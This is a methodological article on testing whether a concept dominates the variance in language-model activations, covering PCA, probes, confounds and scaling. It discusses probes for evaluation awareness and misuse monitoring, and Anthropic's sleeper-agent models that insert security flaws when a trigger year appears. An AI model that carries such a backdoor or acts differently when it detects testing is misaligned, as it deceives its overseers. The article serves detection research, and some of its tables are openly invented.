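# Testing whether a target concept dominates the variation in a model's internal representations

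## What it means for a concept to dominate a representation

An artificial neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, its internal representation of that input, before it produces an output. Researchers who study these numbers often report that one property of the input, such as whether a statement is true or whether a prompt comes from a test, dominates the representation, meaning that it is the main reason the numbers differ between inputs. But "dominates" can refer to several claims of very different strength, and it is easy to mistake evidence for a weak claim as support for a strong one.

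### Activations, variance and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. A stack of layers then works on these vectors in turn. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the vector at any layer as the sum of the starting vector and everything that the layers up to that point have added.

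Activations are the numbers a model computes inside one layer for one input. A researcher picks a layer and a position in the text, often the last token, and records the activations there as a vector of d entries, where d is usually in the thousands. Each vector is a point in d-dimensional space, so a set of inputs gives a cloud of points.

The target concept is the property being tested for dominance. Each input has a label or score for it, such as true or false, English or French, or a politeness rating from 1 to 7. Barez and colleagues also include units of information that people have no word for in their definition of a concept, but a test of dominance needs a concept that someone can label.

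Total variance measures how widely the cloud of points spreads. It is the sum of the variances of the d entries over a stated set of inputs, which equals the mean squared distance of the points from the cloud's centre. A concept's variance share is the fraction of this total explained by the concept's value. For a two-valued label, it is the total variance after replacing each point with the average of all points with the same label, divided by the original total variance.

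A two-dimensional example shows how these quantities can differ. Suppose d is 2 and the points form a cloud that is wider than it is tall. The horizontal entry has variance 9. The vertical entry is either +1 or −1, equally often and regardless of the horizontal position, so its variance is 1 and the total variance is 10. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a cloud spreads most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to those already found, and so on until it has d directions, called the principal components. The variances along them add up to the total variance. Here the first principal component, or leading axis, is horizontal and accounts for 90% of the total.

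If the upper points are coloured red and the lower points blue, a point's colour determines its height exactly but gives no information about its horizontal position, so colour has a variance share of 10%. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each entry by a weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Here it amounts to a straight line across the plane, and a horizontal line through the middle separates red from blue without error. If the right half is red and the left half blue instead, a vertical line separates them and colour follows the leading axis. The variance share then rises to about 57%, given a bell-shaped horizontal spread. It does not reach 90% because colour determines which half a point lies in, but not where in that half.

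Nobody can draw the line by eye in thousands of dimensions, so researchers fit the weights to labelled examples, often with logistic regression. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They subtracted the average activations in deployment contexts (ordinary use) from the average activations in testing contexts and used the difference as the probe's direction.

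### Four claims and the tests that answer them

The weakest claim is that a concept is decodable, which means that a probe can accurately recover it from activations on inputs the probe wasn't trained on. Decodability is weak evidence that the network has learned the concept. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows from older theory that a linear probe can accurately recover a wide class of properties even from an untrained network with random weights, if the network is large enough.

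To measure a concept's share of the variance, the researcher predicts the activations from the concept and records the fraction of total variance explained. A probe does the reverse, predicting the concept from the activations, and its accuracy cannot substitute for the variance share. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the speech model wav2vec2 that identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, yet the speech sounds contributed more to the activations.

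A concept that explains a large share of the total variance is also decodable. For a two-valued concept, all the variance it explains lies along the line joining the two group averages, and the other variation along that line cannot exceed the other variation in the whole space. So if the concept explains 60% of the total variance, it explains at least 60% of the variance along the line, and a probe that uses the line as its direction will do well, provided there are enough inputs to estimate it. Decodability, however, guarantees almost nothing about the concept's share of the variance. For example, *Reading the Room* (2026) reports that a "confusion" signal can be decoded from a recurrent network even though the signal's direction lies 88.2 degrees, almost a right angle, from the space of the top 50 principal components.

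A concept is dominant only in comparison with other sources of variation, so its share of the variance can't establish dominance by itself. A 12% share may be the largest of any measured property, or it may be trivial beside a single unexplained axis that accounts for 40%. The test therefore also needs the principal components and the shares of rival concepts on the same inputs.

Whether the model uses the concept is a causal question, so answering it requires an intervention. In amnesic probing, one of the methods that Barez and colleagues describe, the researcher removes each activation vector's component along the probe's direction and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. If it doesn't, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept, since the model may hold the same information elsewhere. In activation patching, the researcher copies that component from one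 input into the processing of another and checks whether the output shifts accordingly. Observational tests cannot replace these interventions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that the parts of the activations that align best with a truth probe need not be the parts that drive behaviour. Measuring variance is not a substitute either, since *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that relies on two features, one of which carries about ten times the variance of the other.

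### Three grades of dominance

Even as a comparative claim, "dominant" has at least three senses. A concept dominates by majority if it accounts for more than half of the total variance. It is the largest named source if it accounts for more variance than any other concept the researcher has measured. It is the leading axis if its direction is closely aligned with the first principal component. Alignment is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The shares and cosines in the table are invented, and every target concept in it is binary.

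| Target concept | Its share | Largest rival's share | First component's share | Cosine with first component | Majority | Largest named source | Leading axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English or French | 62% | topic, 9% | 66% | 0.97 | yes | yes | yes |
| Formal or casual tone | 54% | layout, 58% | 64% | 0.95 | yes | no | yes |
| Past or present tense | 12% | topic, 5% | 14% | 0.95 | no | yes | yes |
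| Positive or negative sentiment | 12% | length, 7% | 40% | 0.05 | no | yes | no |
| Question or command | 12% | topic, 30% | 14% | 0.95 | no | no | yes |

Tone accounts for more than half of the variance in the representations, but layout accounts for even more. This is possible because the two are strongly correlated, so much of the same variance counts towards both. The shares of correlated concepts therefore do not add up to 100%.

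Sentiment is the largest named source of variation, but an unexplained axis is more than three times as large. Whether a concept ranks as the largest named source depends on which rivals are listed, and a short list makes it easier to rank first. The unexplained axis may not be something anyone would call a concept. *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) reports that, in the small model Gemma 3 4B, the first component at one layer accounted for 92.2% of the variance and tracked the overall length of the activation vectors almost perfectly.

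The distinction between question and command is the first principal component, although topic accounts for two and a half times as much variance. A topic label with twenty values can spread its variance over as many as nineteen directions, none with more variance than the direction for question and command. Because PCA ranks individual directions, a concept that needs many of them can account for more variance than the first component without appearing in it.

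Every target in the table that accounts for a majority of the variance is also the leading axis. For a two-valued concept, this follows from having more than half of the total variance along one line. The first principal component must then lie fairly close to that line, because the squared cosine of the angle between them is at least as large as the variance share. At a share of 54%, for example, the angle is at most 43 degrees. This constraint doesn't apply to concepts with many values, so a topic label could account for 55% of the variance and be unrelated to the first component.

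Majority is the most demanding of the three in practice, and it is close to Kutluozen and colleagues' definition of a "linear world model". Their definition limits the ratio of leftover variance to variance aligned with a given set of concepts. A ratio of 1 means that half the variance is aligned with those concepts.

### Why researchers ask

Whether a concept dominates matters most when searching for it without labels, because unsupervised methods such as PCA and clustering return whatever varies most in the activations. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) gave the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla movie reviews to classify as positive or negative, with and without a random word, either "Banana" or "Shed", at the end of each prompt. The unsupervised methods sorted the reviews by sentiment with high accuracy when the word was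 absent. Adding it reduced their accuracy on sentiment to 50%, which is chance, and PCA and k-means clustering sorted the prompts by the random word instead. Sentiment was still visible in the activations as a weaker grouping, so the methods had found it in the original prompts only because it was the most prominent feature there.

A plot usually shows only two or three components, so it can leave out much of the variation in a model's representations. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) applies PCA to a model's representations of 385 personality traits, finds 37% of the variance on the first component and 22% on the second, and calls the result the "dominant global geometry" of the model's personality space. A plot of these two components leaves out the other 41% of the variance.

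Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied characters instead of traits. They asked three models to play 275 roles, averaged the activations for each role, and ran PCA on the averages. The direction from the average role to the model's default assistant character had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component at the middle layer of every model. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) summarizes this in a caption: "Persona space is structured mainly by the assistant axis." That seems fair as a claim about the leading axis of the role averages, but it would be wrong as a claim about the models' activations in general, because Lu and colleagues also measured ordinary chat responses, where all the persona components together explained 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance.

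The most practical reason to test whether a concept dominates is monitoring. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind has put probes into the public versions of its Gemini models to catch attempts at cyber misuse. Probes add little computation because the model already computes the activations they read. A probe can work well even when its concept accounts for a tiny share of the variance, as long as the concept is decodable. But if a confound, a second property that varied together with the concept in the training data, moves the activations more strongly, the probe may have learned to follow the confound instead.

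Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found a probe doing this. The probe was supposed to tell evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and its training data contrasted benchmark questions with casual user messages. When user messages were rewritten in benchmark format, the probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluation. Training on data that crossed context with format reduced this error to 7.2%.

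### An invented data set

In an invented example with the same structure, a model processes 1,000 prompts, 500 from evaluations and 500 from deployment. Its activations at the chosen layer have d = 4,096 entries, so the data form a table of 1,000 rows and 4,096 columns. The target concept is context, which is either evaluation or deployment. Format is the obvious confound, because multiple-choice questions are common in evaluations and rare in deployment.

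| Context (invented counts) | Multiple-choice | Free-form | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Deployment | 100 | 400 | 500 |

Context and format correlate at 0.6. If evaluation and multiple-choice are scored as +1 and deployment and free-form as −1, both scores average zero and have variance 1, so their correlation is the average of their product. The product is +1 for the 800 prompts where the scores match and −1 for the other 200, which gives (800 − 200) / 1,000.

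The claim that context dominates these activations could mean that context accounts for over half of the total variance across the 1,000 prompts, or that it accounts for more than format, length and topic do. It could also mean that the first principal component runs roughly from the average deployment prompt to the average evaluation prompt. The correlation between context and format complicates all three readings. If format moved the activations and context had no effect of its own, the average evaluation prompt would still differ from the average deployment prompt, because four in five evaluation prompts are multiple-choice. Context would then account for 36% (0.6 squared) as much variance as format does.

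## Choosing and balancing the inputs

A variance share describes a set of inputs, a layer and a token position as much as it describes a model. The dependence on inputs is easiest to see for a two-valued concept. Suppose that a fraction p of the inputs has the concept, that the two group averages lie a distance D apart, and that the inputs spread around their own group's average with a total variance of W. Replacing each point with its group average leaves a variance of p(1 − p)D², so

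variance share = p(1 − p)D² / (p(1 − p)D² + W).

The researcher sets p by choosing how many inputs of each kind to collect, and strongly influences W by choosing how much they differ in other respects. These choices can change the concept's share even when the model and the distance between the two averages stay the same. Suppose D = 2 and W = 9. With groups of equal size, the concept contributes a variance of 1, so its share is 1/10, or 10%. If only one input in twenty has the concept, the share falls to about 2%. If the groups are equal again but all the inputs come from a single topic, W might drop to 3, which would raise the share to 25%.

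### Natural and constructed inputs

Natural inputs, such as logs of real conversations, show what a model processes in ordinary use. But the target concept may hardly vary in them, and when it does, other properties often vary with it. Constructed inputs are written to vary the concept, but whoever writes them also decides, sometimes without noticing, which differences PCA can find.

Lu and colleagues used both kinds in their Assistant Axis study of January 2026. A language model helped them write the 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and five system prompts (instructions that precede a conversation) for each. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role. Another model classified each response as full role-play, partial role-play that still identified the speaker as an AI, or no role-play. Lu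 and colleagues dropped the responses with no role-play and averaged the activations over all response tokens separately for full and partial role-play, so one role could produce two vectors. After they removed roles with too few usable responses, 377 vectors remained for Llama, 448 for Gemma and 463 for Qwen.

In PCA on these vectors, it took 4 components to explain 70% of the variance in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. In all three models, the first component ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as the bard, to roles like evaluator and reviewer. The model's default assistant character was not included in the PCA, yet its position on this component was only 3% of the range from the end. On the other leading components, it was well inside the range. This is good evidence that the first component is related to resemblance to the assistant.

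The evidence that the first component coincides with the contrast vector, which runs from the average role to the default assistant, is weaker. The cosine between them was above 0.71 at the middle layers and above 0.60 at every layer. Two unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions would usually have a cosine near zero, so this is a strong resemblance. But a cosine of 0.71 is an angle of about 45 degrees, which means only about half of the contrast vector's squared length lies along the first component.

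The study's appendix plots the first component's share of the variance for each model, but the text does not state the figures. The component counts imply a minimum. If the four largest components together account for 70% of the variance, the largest must account for at least a quarter of that. The first component's share is therefore at least 17.5% in Gemma, 8.75% in Qwen and 3.7% in Llama. These minimums are too low to show that the first component accounts for most of the variance in any of the models.

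The finding also did not hold in Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier version of one of the models, Llama 3.3 70B. Its first component did not clearly separate assistant-like roles from the others, and the default assistant did not fall at one end. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone repeating the work on another model use the contrast vector rather than the first component.

For natural inputs, the researchers used 18,777 assistant responses from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The persona components explained 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance on these inputs. This is a generous estimate of persona's share because it includes all variation along the persona directions, and some of that may come from differences in subject matter that move activations the same way. Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, accurately describes the components in its public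 summary as the main axes of variation "among our persona set".

A different set of personas gives a different main axis. In *The Granularity Axis*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) followed nearly the same procedure as Lu and colleagues, with the same 240 questions, but used 75 roles of their own. They chose 15 roles at each of five levels of social scale, with roles such as a worried parent at the lowest level and the president of the World Bank at the highest. The first component ran from small scale to large. In Qwen3-32B, which both papers studied, it accounted for 46.0% of the variance and had a cosine of 0.98 with the difference between the average large-scale role and the average small-scale role. In the smaller Qwen3-8B, it accounted for 52.6% of the variance.

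The new axis is distinct from the Assistant Axis. Qin and colleagues compared the two in two 8-billion-parameter models and found cosines of only 0.23 and 0.35. The two studies are still compatible, because each result describes the leading axis of a particular list of roles as a model represents it. One list has equal numbers of roles at five levels of social scale, so much of its variation is in social scale. The other includes ghosts, bards and consultants, who differ greatly in how far they are from a helpful professional. Neither list is a sample from a natural population of personas, so there is no obvious way to decide which axis is the leading one for personas in general.

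The same thing happens with traits. When Lu and colleagues replaced their roles with 240 character traits, the first component ran roughly from conscientious to impulsive. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, which used 385 traits, the two leading components were an intellectual axis and a social one. The two studies also used different models and methods, so this comparison is looser than the one between the two lists of roles.

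The choice of language is easy to overlook because researchers often work only in English. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted the assistant contrast vector from Qwen3-32B in 31 languages, using 30 of the original roles and 50 of the questions. The cosine similarity between the English vector and those for the other 30 languages averaged 0.743, ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Vectors from two separate English runs had a cosine similarity of 0.969, so noise in the procedure does not explain the differences between languages. Similarity to English was higher for languages with more text on the web, averaging 0.846 for the best-resourced group and 0.577 for the worst-resourced.

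Some of this may come from the inputs and not from the model. GPT-5.6 Sol translated all the prompts and questions, and no human checked the results. Two Swahili runs agreed at 0.886, but repeating a run with the same translations also repeats any errors in them. The model also played its roles less fully in the worst-resourced languages, where 38% of responses received the top role-play score, compared with 82% in the best-resourced. Yoo and colleagues kept only the top-scoring responses but found the same trends when they used all responses. They compared contrast vectors, so their results do not show whether the assistant direction is the leading axis in Swahili. The results are enough to show that reports of findings from English prompts should specify the language.

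### Averages and pairs

Both role studies ran PCA on averages, which explains much of why persona accounts for a so much larger share of the variance among roles than in ordinary chat. Suppose the role accounts for 10% of the variance across single responses, and the other 90% varies independently between responses. Averaging 1,200 responses per role divides that 90% by 1,200, leaving 0.075%, so the role accounts for more than 99% of the variance across the averages. Asking every role the same questions has a similar effect, because anything a question contributes equally to all roles is the same in every average and adds no variance.

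Averaging within each role is a sensible way to find a direction, because it removes variation that would otherwise hide it. But a share computed from these averages describes only the differences between roles' averages. Estimating the concept's share of the variation among activations for individual inputs requires the individual responses.

Contrast pairs also remove unwanted variation. Each pair consists of two texts that differ in the target concept and as little else as possible, such as correct and incorrect versions of the same code. Subtracting one text's activation vector from the other's cancels whatever the texts have in common. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes two common ways to turn these pairs into a direction. One takes the difference between the average activations of the positive and negative examples. The other subtracts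 the mean from the pairs' difference vectors and takes the first principal component of the result.

The subtraction changes the concept's share of the variance, often greatly. In the invented case with D = 2 and W = 9, suppose that 8 of the 9 units of other variance come from the topic, which both members of a pair share, and 1 unit is particular to each text. Across single texts, the concept's share is still 10%. Subtracting one member of each pair from the other removes the topic's contribution. The concept then contributes D² = 4 to the mean squared length of a difference vector and the variance particular to each text contributes 1 per text, so the concept's share is 4/6, or 67%. A first component computed from such differences can match the concept almost perfectly even though the concept is a minor source of variation in the activations.

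The order of subtraction also matters for PCA. If the researcher always subtracts the negative text's representation from the positive one's, the mean of the difference vectors is the concept's average effect, and centring removes it. The first component then shows how the pairs differ from one another, which may have little to do with the concept. If the order is random, about half the differences point each way, so their mean is close to zero and the first component can recover the concept. Using the difference between the two group averages instead of PCA also avoids the problem.

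### Layer and token position

A 2024 result from Anthropic shows that a concept can dominate the variation at one layer, on one kind of input, and be inconspicuous elsewhere. The researchers studied "sleeper agents", models they had trained to misbehave on a hidden trigger. These models answered coding questions with secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws, which the researchers called defecting, when it gave the year as 2024. The models answered other questions normally in either year.

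The researchers ran PCA on last-token activations for coding questions, some with the trigger and some without. The first component appeared to separate the two groups about 45% of the way through the layers. There was no such separation in early layers, and it weakened gradually in later ones. To choose where to look, the researchers had computed the ratio of between-group to within-group variance at each layer, and the component appeared clearly where this ratio peaked. Questions unrelated to coding hardly separated along the same direction, although they carried the same year markers. This suggests that the component reflected whether the model was going to defect, not just which year the prompt mentioned.

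The separation was large enough for crude methods to find. The researchers tried 1,000 random directions as detectors, and the best scored 95.3% on a measure where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. The evidence is good for the narrow claim that defection was the leading axis on coding questions at the middle layers of some of these models.

It supports little beyond that. A set of only coding questions has less variety than ordinary traffic, which keeps W small and raises the share of anything that does vary within the set. The model also learned its trigger through training that rewarded one sharp distinction. The researchers cautioned that the feature might be prominent because of how they inserted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive without such training might not show it.

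The choice of token position can matter as much as the choice of layer. A mean over response tokens can reflect the wording of the model's reply. A model playing a central bank governor uses different words from one playing a worried parent, so the activations on those words will differ whether or not the model represents social scale. Activations at the last prompt token avoid this problem because they are computed before the model has written anything.

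Qin and colleagues tested whether differences in wording explained the ordering of the roles from small to large scale by giving every role the same continuation to process in place of its own response. The ordering remained, with rank correlations of 0.934 in Qwen3-8B and 0.964 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so wording can't fully explain it. However, the direction of the axis depended on the position from which it was computed. In Qwen, the axis computed from the end of the role prompt had a cosine of only 0.16 with the axis computed from response averages.

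The amount of variation tied to social scale changed too. In a separate test with controls for emotional tone and formality, Qin and colleagues measured social scale's partial R² (the fraction it explains of the variation left after the controls). It was 0.937 in Qwen and 0.743 in Llama at the role prompt, but 0.036 and 0.153 during the identical continuations. The levels remained almost perfectly ordered at both positions, so a researcher who looked only at the ordering would have missed this drop.

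The right token position depends on the claim. The last token of the prompt suits a claim about how the model represents a request before it answers, and a mean over the response suits one about how it behaves while answering. If a researcher tries several layers and positions and reports the one with the largest share, the test against chance has to account for that selection.

### Breaking a confound by design

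In the invented set of 1,000 prompts, 400 of the 500 evaluation prompts are multiple-choice and 400 of the 500 deployment prompts are free-form. The most direct remedy is to cross the two factors, which means including every combination of context and format in equal numbers. One way is to keep 100 prompts from each of the four combinations and discard the other 600. Another is to write 300 more free-form evaluation prompts and 300 more multiple-choice deployment prompts, which brings the total to 1,600.

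Either way, the correlation between context and format drops from 0.6 to zero. Half of the evaluation prompts and half of the deployment prompts are now multiple-choice, so format shifts both averages equally and its effect cancels when the researcher compares them. Context therefore no longer gets 36% of format's share through the correlation alone.

Crossing takes extra work and can also make the prompt set unlike the traffic that a deployed model receives. Free-form evaluations and multiple-choice requests from users may be rare in that traffic, but they make up half of a crossed set. Researchers can use the crossed set to measure what context contributes when format is balanced, and a natural set to measure how the activations vary in practice, confounds included. When new prompts are impossible to obtain, statistical adjustment can partly replace crossing, but it needs at least some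 prompts in the rare combinations.

Devbunova built a crossed set of this kind in March 2026 to test probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use. The benchmark questions came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which are standard tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic. The casual user messages came from ShareGPT, a collection of shared chatbot conversations. For casual evaluation prompts, Devbunova used the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a conversational reasoning test. The fourth combination, deployment prompts in benchmark format, rarely occurs naturally, so Devbunova used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite ShareGPT messages as benchmark questions.

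Length has too many values to cross, so it needed separate treatment. The benchmark prompts had a median of 248 characters and the casual messages 113, so a probe could have separated them by length alone. Devbunova divided the benchmark prompts into 30 bins by length and drew the same number of casual messages as benchmark prompts for each bin. This left 1,076 prompts of each kind with nearly the same spread of lengths. The matching covered only these two groups, so the rewritten prompts remained slightly longer and the MuTual lines shorter.

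Rewriting prompts to remove one confound can introduce another. DeepSeek-V3 had filled in answers in some of the rewritten prompts, which real benchmark questions would not contain. Before Devbunova removed these answers, the standard probe, trained only on benchmark questions and casual user messages, classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation. Afterwards it classified 94% to 95% as evaluation, so the answers had masked part of the effect of format.

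The table gives the percentage of each group that this probe and the crossed probe, which was trained on all four groups, classified as evaluation at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Prompts | True context | Format | Standard probe | Crossed probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | evaluation | benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual opening lines | evaluation | casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
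| ShareGPT messages | deployment | casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten ShareGPT messages | deployment | benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe classified inputs by format almost without exception. It looked nearly perfect on the two groups from its own training contrast, and only the other two combinations revealed its reliance on format. The results were similar at every layer Devbunova reported. A further rewrite gave the user messages a formal, academic tone but kept their free-form structure. The probe classified almost none of these as evaluation, which showed that it had picked up the benchmark template rather than formal language.

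This is strong evidence against the standard probe as a detector of evaluation context. The success of the crossed probe is harder to interpret. Devbunova tested it on held-out prompts, but they came from the same four groups as the training prompts. Both deployment groups derive from ShareGPT and neither evaluation group does, so a probe could score well by recognizing ShareGPT content, even if the model did not represent evaluation. The MuTual lines are also a loose proxy for evaluation, because a reader who saw only the first line of a dialogue, without the question that follows it, would have little reason to think it came from a test. The rewrites have a similar weakness, since DeepSeek-V3 rewrote only the messages that fitted a benchmark template, and those may not be typical of what users send.

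The study tests only linear probes on one model, as Devbunova acknowledges. It measured classification rather than variance, so it cannot show whether format or context accounts for more of the variation in the activations. The crossed set would allow that comparison because its four groups are equal in size, which makes format and context uncorrelated and lets the variance due to each be measured separately.

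A researcher can separate a concept from the source of its examples by fitting the direction on some sources and testing it on another that was held out entirely. Qin and colleagues did something close to this in their controlled test, which crossed five levels of social scale with emotional tone and formality in eight subject areas. They computed the axis from seven areas and used it to order the levels in the eighth. The average rank correlation ranged from 0.887 to 1.000 across the models and token positions they compared, so the ordering did not depend on the subject areas used to compute the axis. An equivalent test of evaluation context would need several independent sources of evaluation prompts and several of deployment prompts, in both formats.

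## Choosing the scale on which variance is measured

A concept's variance share also depends on the units of the activations. Similarly, in PCA on people's heights and weights, recording height in millimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by a million, which can make height the first component. Activations have no natural units, and their scale depends partly on arbitrary details of training.

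Multiplying one entry of a layer's output by 10 and dividing every weight that the next layer applies to that entry by 10 leaves the network's output the same for every input, but makes the entry's variance 100 times as large. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, raised this as a drawback of using PCA on pairs of opposite answers, calling variance "not an intrinsic quantity" to a network's behaviour. They also tried the ratio of the variance within two clusters to the total variance along the same direction, which avoids the problem because rescaling the direction changes both variances equally. But this ratio measures how cleanly the clusters separate, not how much of the total variation they account for.

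Yao, Li and Liu (2026) give a general rule in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If a change of parameters alters a quantity but not what the network computes, that quantity is a property of the parameters, not of the model. The range of such changes depends on where in the network the activations come from. In attention, the step in which tokens exchange information, each token gets a query vector and a key vector, and the product of one token's query with another's key determines how strongly the first attends to the second. Doubling one entry in every query and halving the same entry in every key leaves all these products unchanged, so PCA on keys depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. A common way of encoding token positions restricts these changes but doesn't rule them all out.

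The scale of the residual stream is less arbitrary. Rescaling queries against keys has no effect there, and its entries can't be freely rescaled one by one, because most transformers divide the vector by a measure of its overall size before each block. Even so, raw variance is only one way of weighing directions against each other, so a variance share is meaningful only on a stated scale. Yao and colleagues accept that the variances in one trained set of weights are plain facts, but point out that a claim about anything more general than that training run needs evidence that the result recurs in others.

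### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

The choice of scale matters mainly when entries have different variances, as they do in many transformers. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) studied four early language models whose activations had 768 entries. They found that one to five of these entries, which they called "rogue dimensions", often dominated the cosine similarity between tokens. In the final layer of one model, XLNet, one entry averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. After they removed that layer's most influential entry, similarities computed from the other 767 explained less than 3% of the variation in the original similarities. But setting such entries to zero in the final layers of XLNet and GPT-2 hardly changed the models' predictions.

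PCA subtracts each entry's average, so a large average does no harm. These entries were a problem because they also had very high variance, and their values depended heavily on whether a token was a full stop or the first in the text.

Papers on newer models usually call the extreme values massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes them as hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, confined to a few entries, concentrated at a single token position, and largely the same for every input. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), a few early feed-forward blocks (the parts of a layer that process each token separately) create them, and they then persist in the residual stream through the middle layers.

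Their effect on PCA can be very large. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first component accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. They also recomputed PCA without the first token of each text, and again without special tokens, such as the start-of-text marker.

| Model | First component's share, all tokens | Without the first token | Without special tokens either |
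|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

In the last two models, dropping these tokens makes little difference, so a fixed rule about positions is not enough. Filtering by vector length can work better. In a related model, Qwen3-8B-Base, Delisle and Tan dropped the 0.8% of tokens whose vectors were more than five times the median length, and the first component's share of the variance at layer 7 fell from 99.7% to 2.9%. So few tokens can have this effect because variance depends on squared distance. If 0.8% of tokens lie 100 times the ordinary spread away from the rest, they add about 79 times the ordinary variance (0.008 × 0.992 × 100²), which is 99% of the new total.

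The problem also varies with depth. In Pythia-160M, the first component accounted for 5% of the variance at the input, 93% at layer 4 and 6% after the normalization before the output. In untrained copies, its share stayed at about 5% or less at every depth, so the concentration comes from training. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that variance was spread over fewer directions in the middle layers of all eight models examined.

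Not every measurement shows such extremes. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values near 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where one or two components explained 50% to 90% of the variance at the affected depths. In Llama-3-8B, the values peaked at 30 to 40, and it took hundreds of components to explain the same percentages. Delisle and Tan found that the outliers in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B were concentrated at the start token, so the two Llama results probably differ because the studies included different tokens. Outliers also depend on training. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites a team that replaced the usual optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model without the usual outliers.

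### Differences in vector length

Differences in vector length can still dominate the variance when only the last token of each prompt is recorded, even though this excludes the first position. The Gemma 3 4B result mentioned earlier came from last-token activations, which Lee recorded at layer 12 in August 2026 for 85 statements, some coherent and others contradictory, paradoxical or unclear. The first component held 92.2% of the variance, and its correlation with vector length was 0.99995. This happens when all the vectors point in nearly the same direction but differ in length, because subtracting the mean then leaves mostly differences along that shared direction.

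After Lee scaled every vector to length 1, the first component's share of the variance fell to 26.1%. A probe at the same layer could tell coherent from incoherent statements with 69% balanced accuracy, so the raw plot gave a poor picture of what the activations contained. However, the raw activations did vary mainly in length. The 26.1% does not correct the share measured before scaling, because the two are shares of different totals.

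### Six scales

In the table, x is an activation vector, ‖x‖ is its length, and m is the mean vector over all inputs. sᵢ is the standard deviation of entry i of x. The principal components v₁, v₂, … each have length 1, and their variances are λ₁, λ₂, …. C is the covariance matrix of the model's output vectors, one for each token in its vocabulary.

| Scale | Activations after the change |
|---|---|
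| Centring only | x − m |
| Unit length | x / ‖x‖, then centred |
| Standardization | (xᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ for each entry i |
| Removal of the top component | (x − m) − [v₁ · (x − m)] v₁ |
| Whitening | [vⱼ · (x − m)] / √λⱼ for each component j |
| Output-layer inner product | C^(1/2) (x − m) |

Centring the activations without rescaling them keeps them on the model's original scale and leaves the researcher nothing to tune. Rotating the space or multiplying all activations by the same number doesn't change the shares of variance. But a handful of entries or tokens can determine the result.

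One reason to scale each vector to unit length is that most transformers normalize the vector before each block, so its overall length has little direct effect on what the block computes. But if a concept shows up mainly as a difference in length, this scaling removes it. It also doesn't make a token with massive activations resemble other tokens, because the few huge entries still account for nearly all of that token's length. By contrast, dividing a whole set of vectors by their average length, as Burns and colleagues did, leaves every share of the variance within the set unchanged.

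Standardization gives every entry a variance of 1, so no single entry can dominate. Timkey and van Schijndel compared several of these corrections by how well the resulting word similarities matched human ratings. Standardization worked best, and it improved on the raw activations in nearly every layer. Centring alone failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions had exceptionally high variance. However, the best scale for matching human ratings of word similarity may not be the best for measuring variance.

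Standardization gives an entry that barely varies the same weight as one that varies widely. It can also hide ordinary variation when an entry has rare extreme values. If an entry equals 1,000 on 1% of tokens and varies by about 1 on the rest, its standard deviation is about 100, so dividing by it shrinks the ordinary variation to about 0.01. The researcher should therefore filter out such tokens before standardizing.

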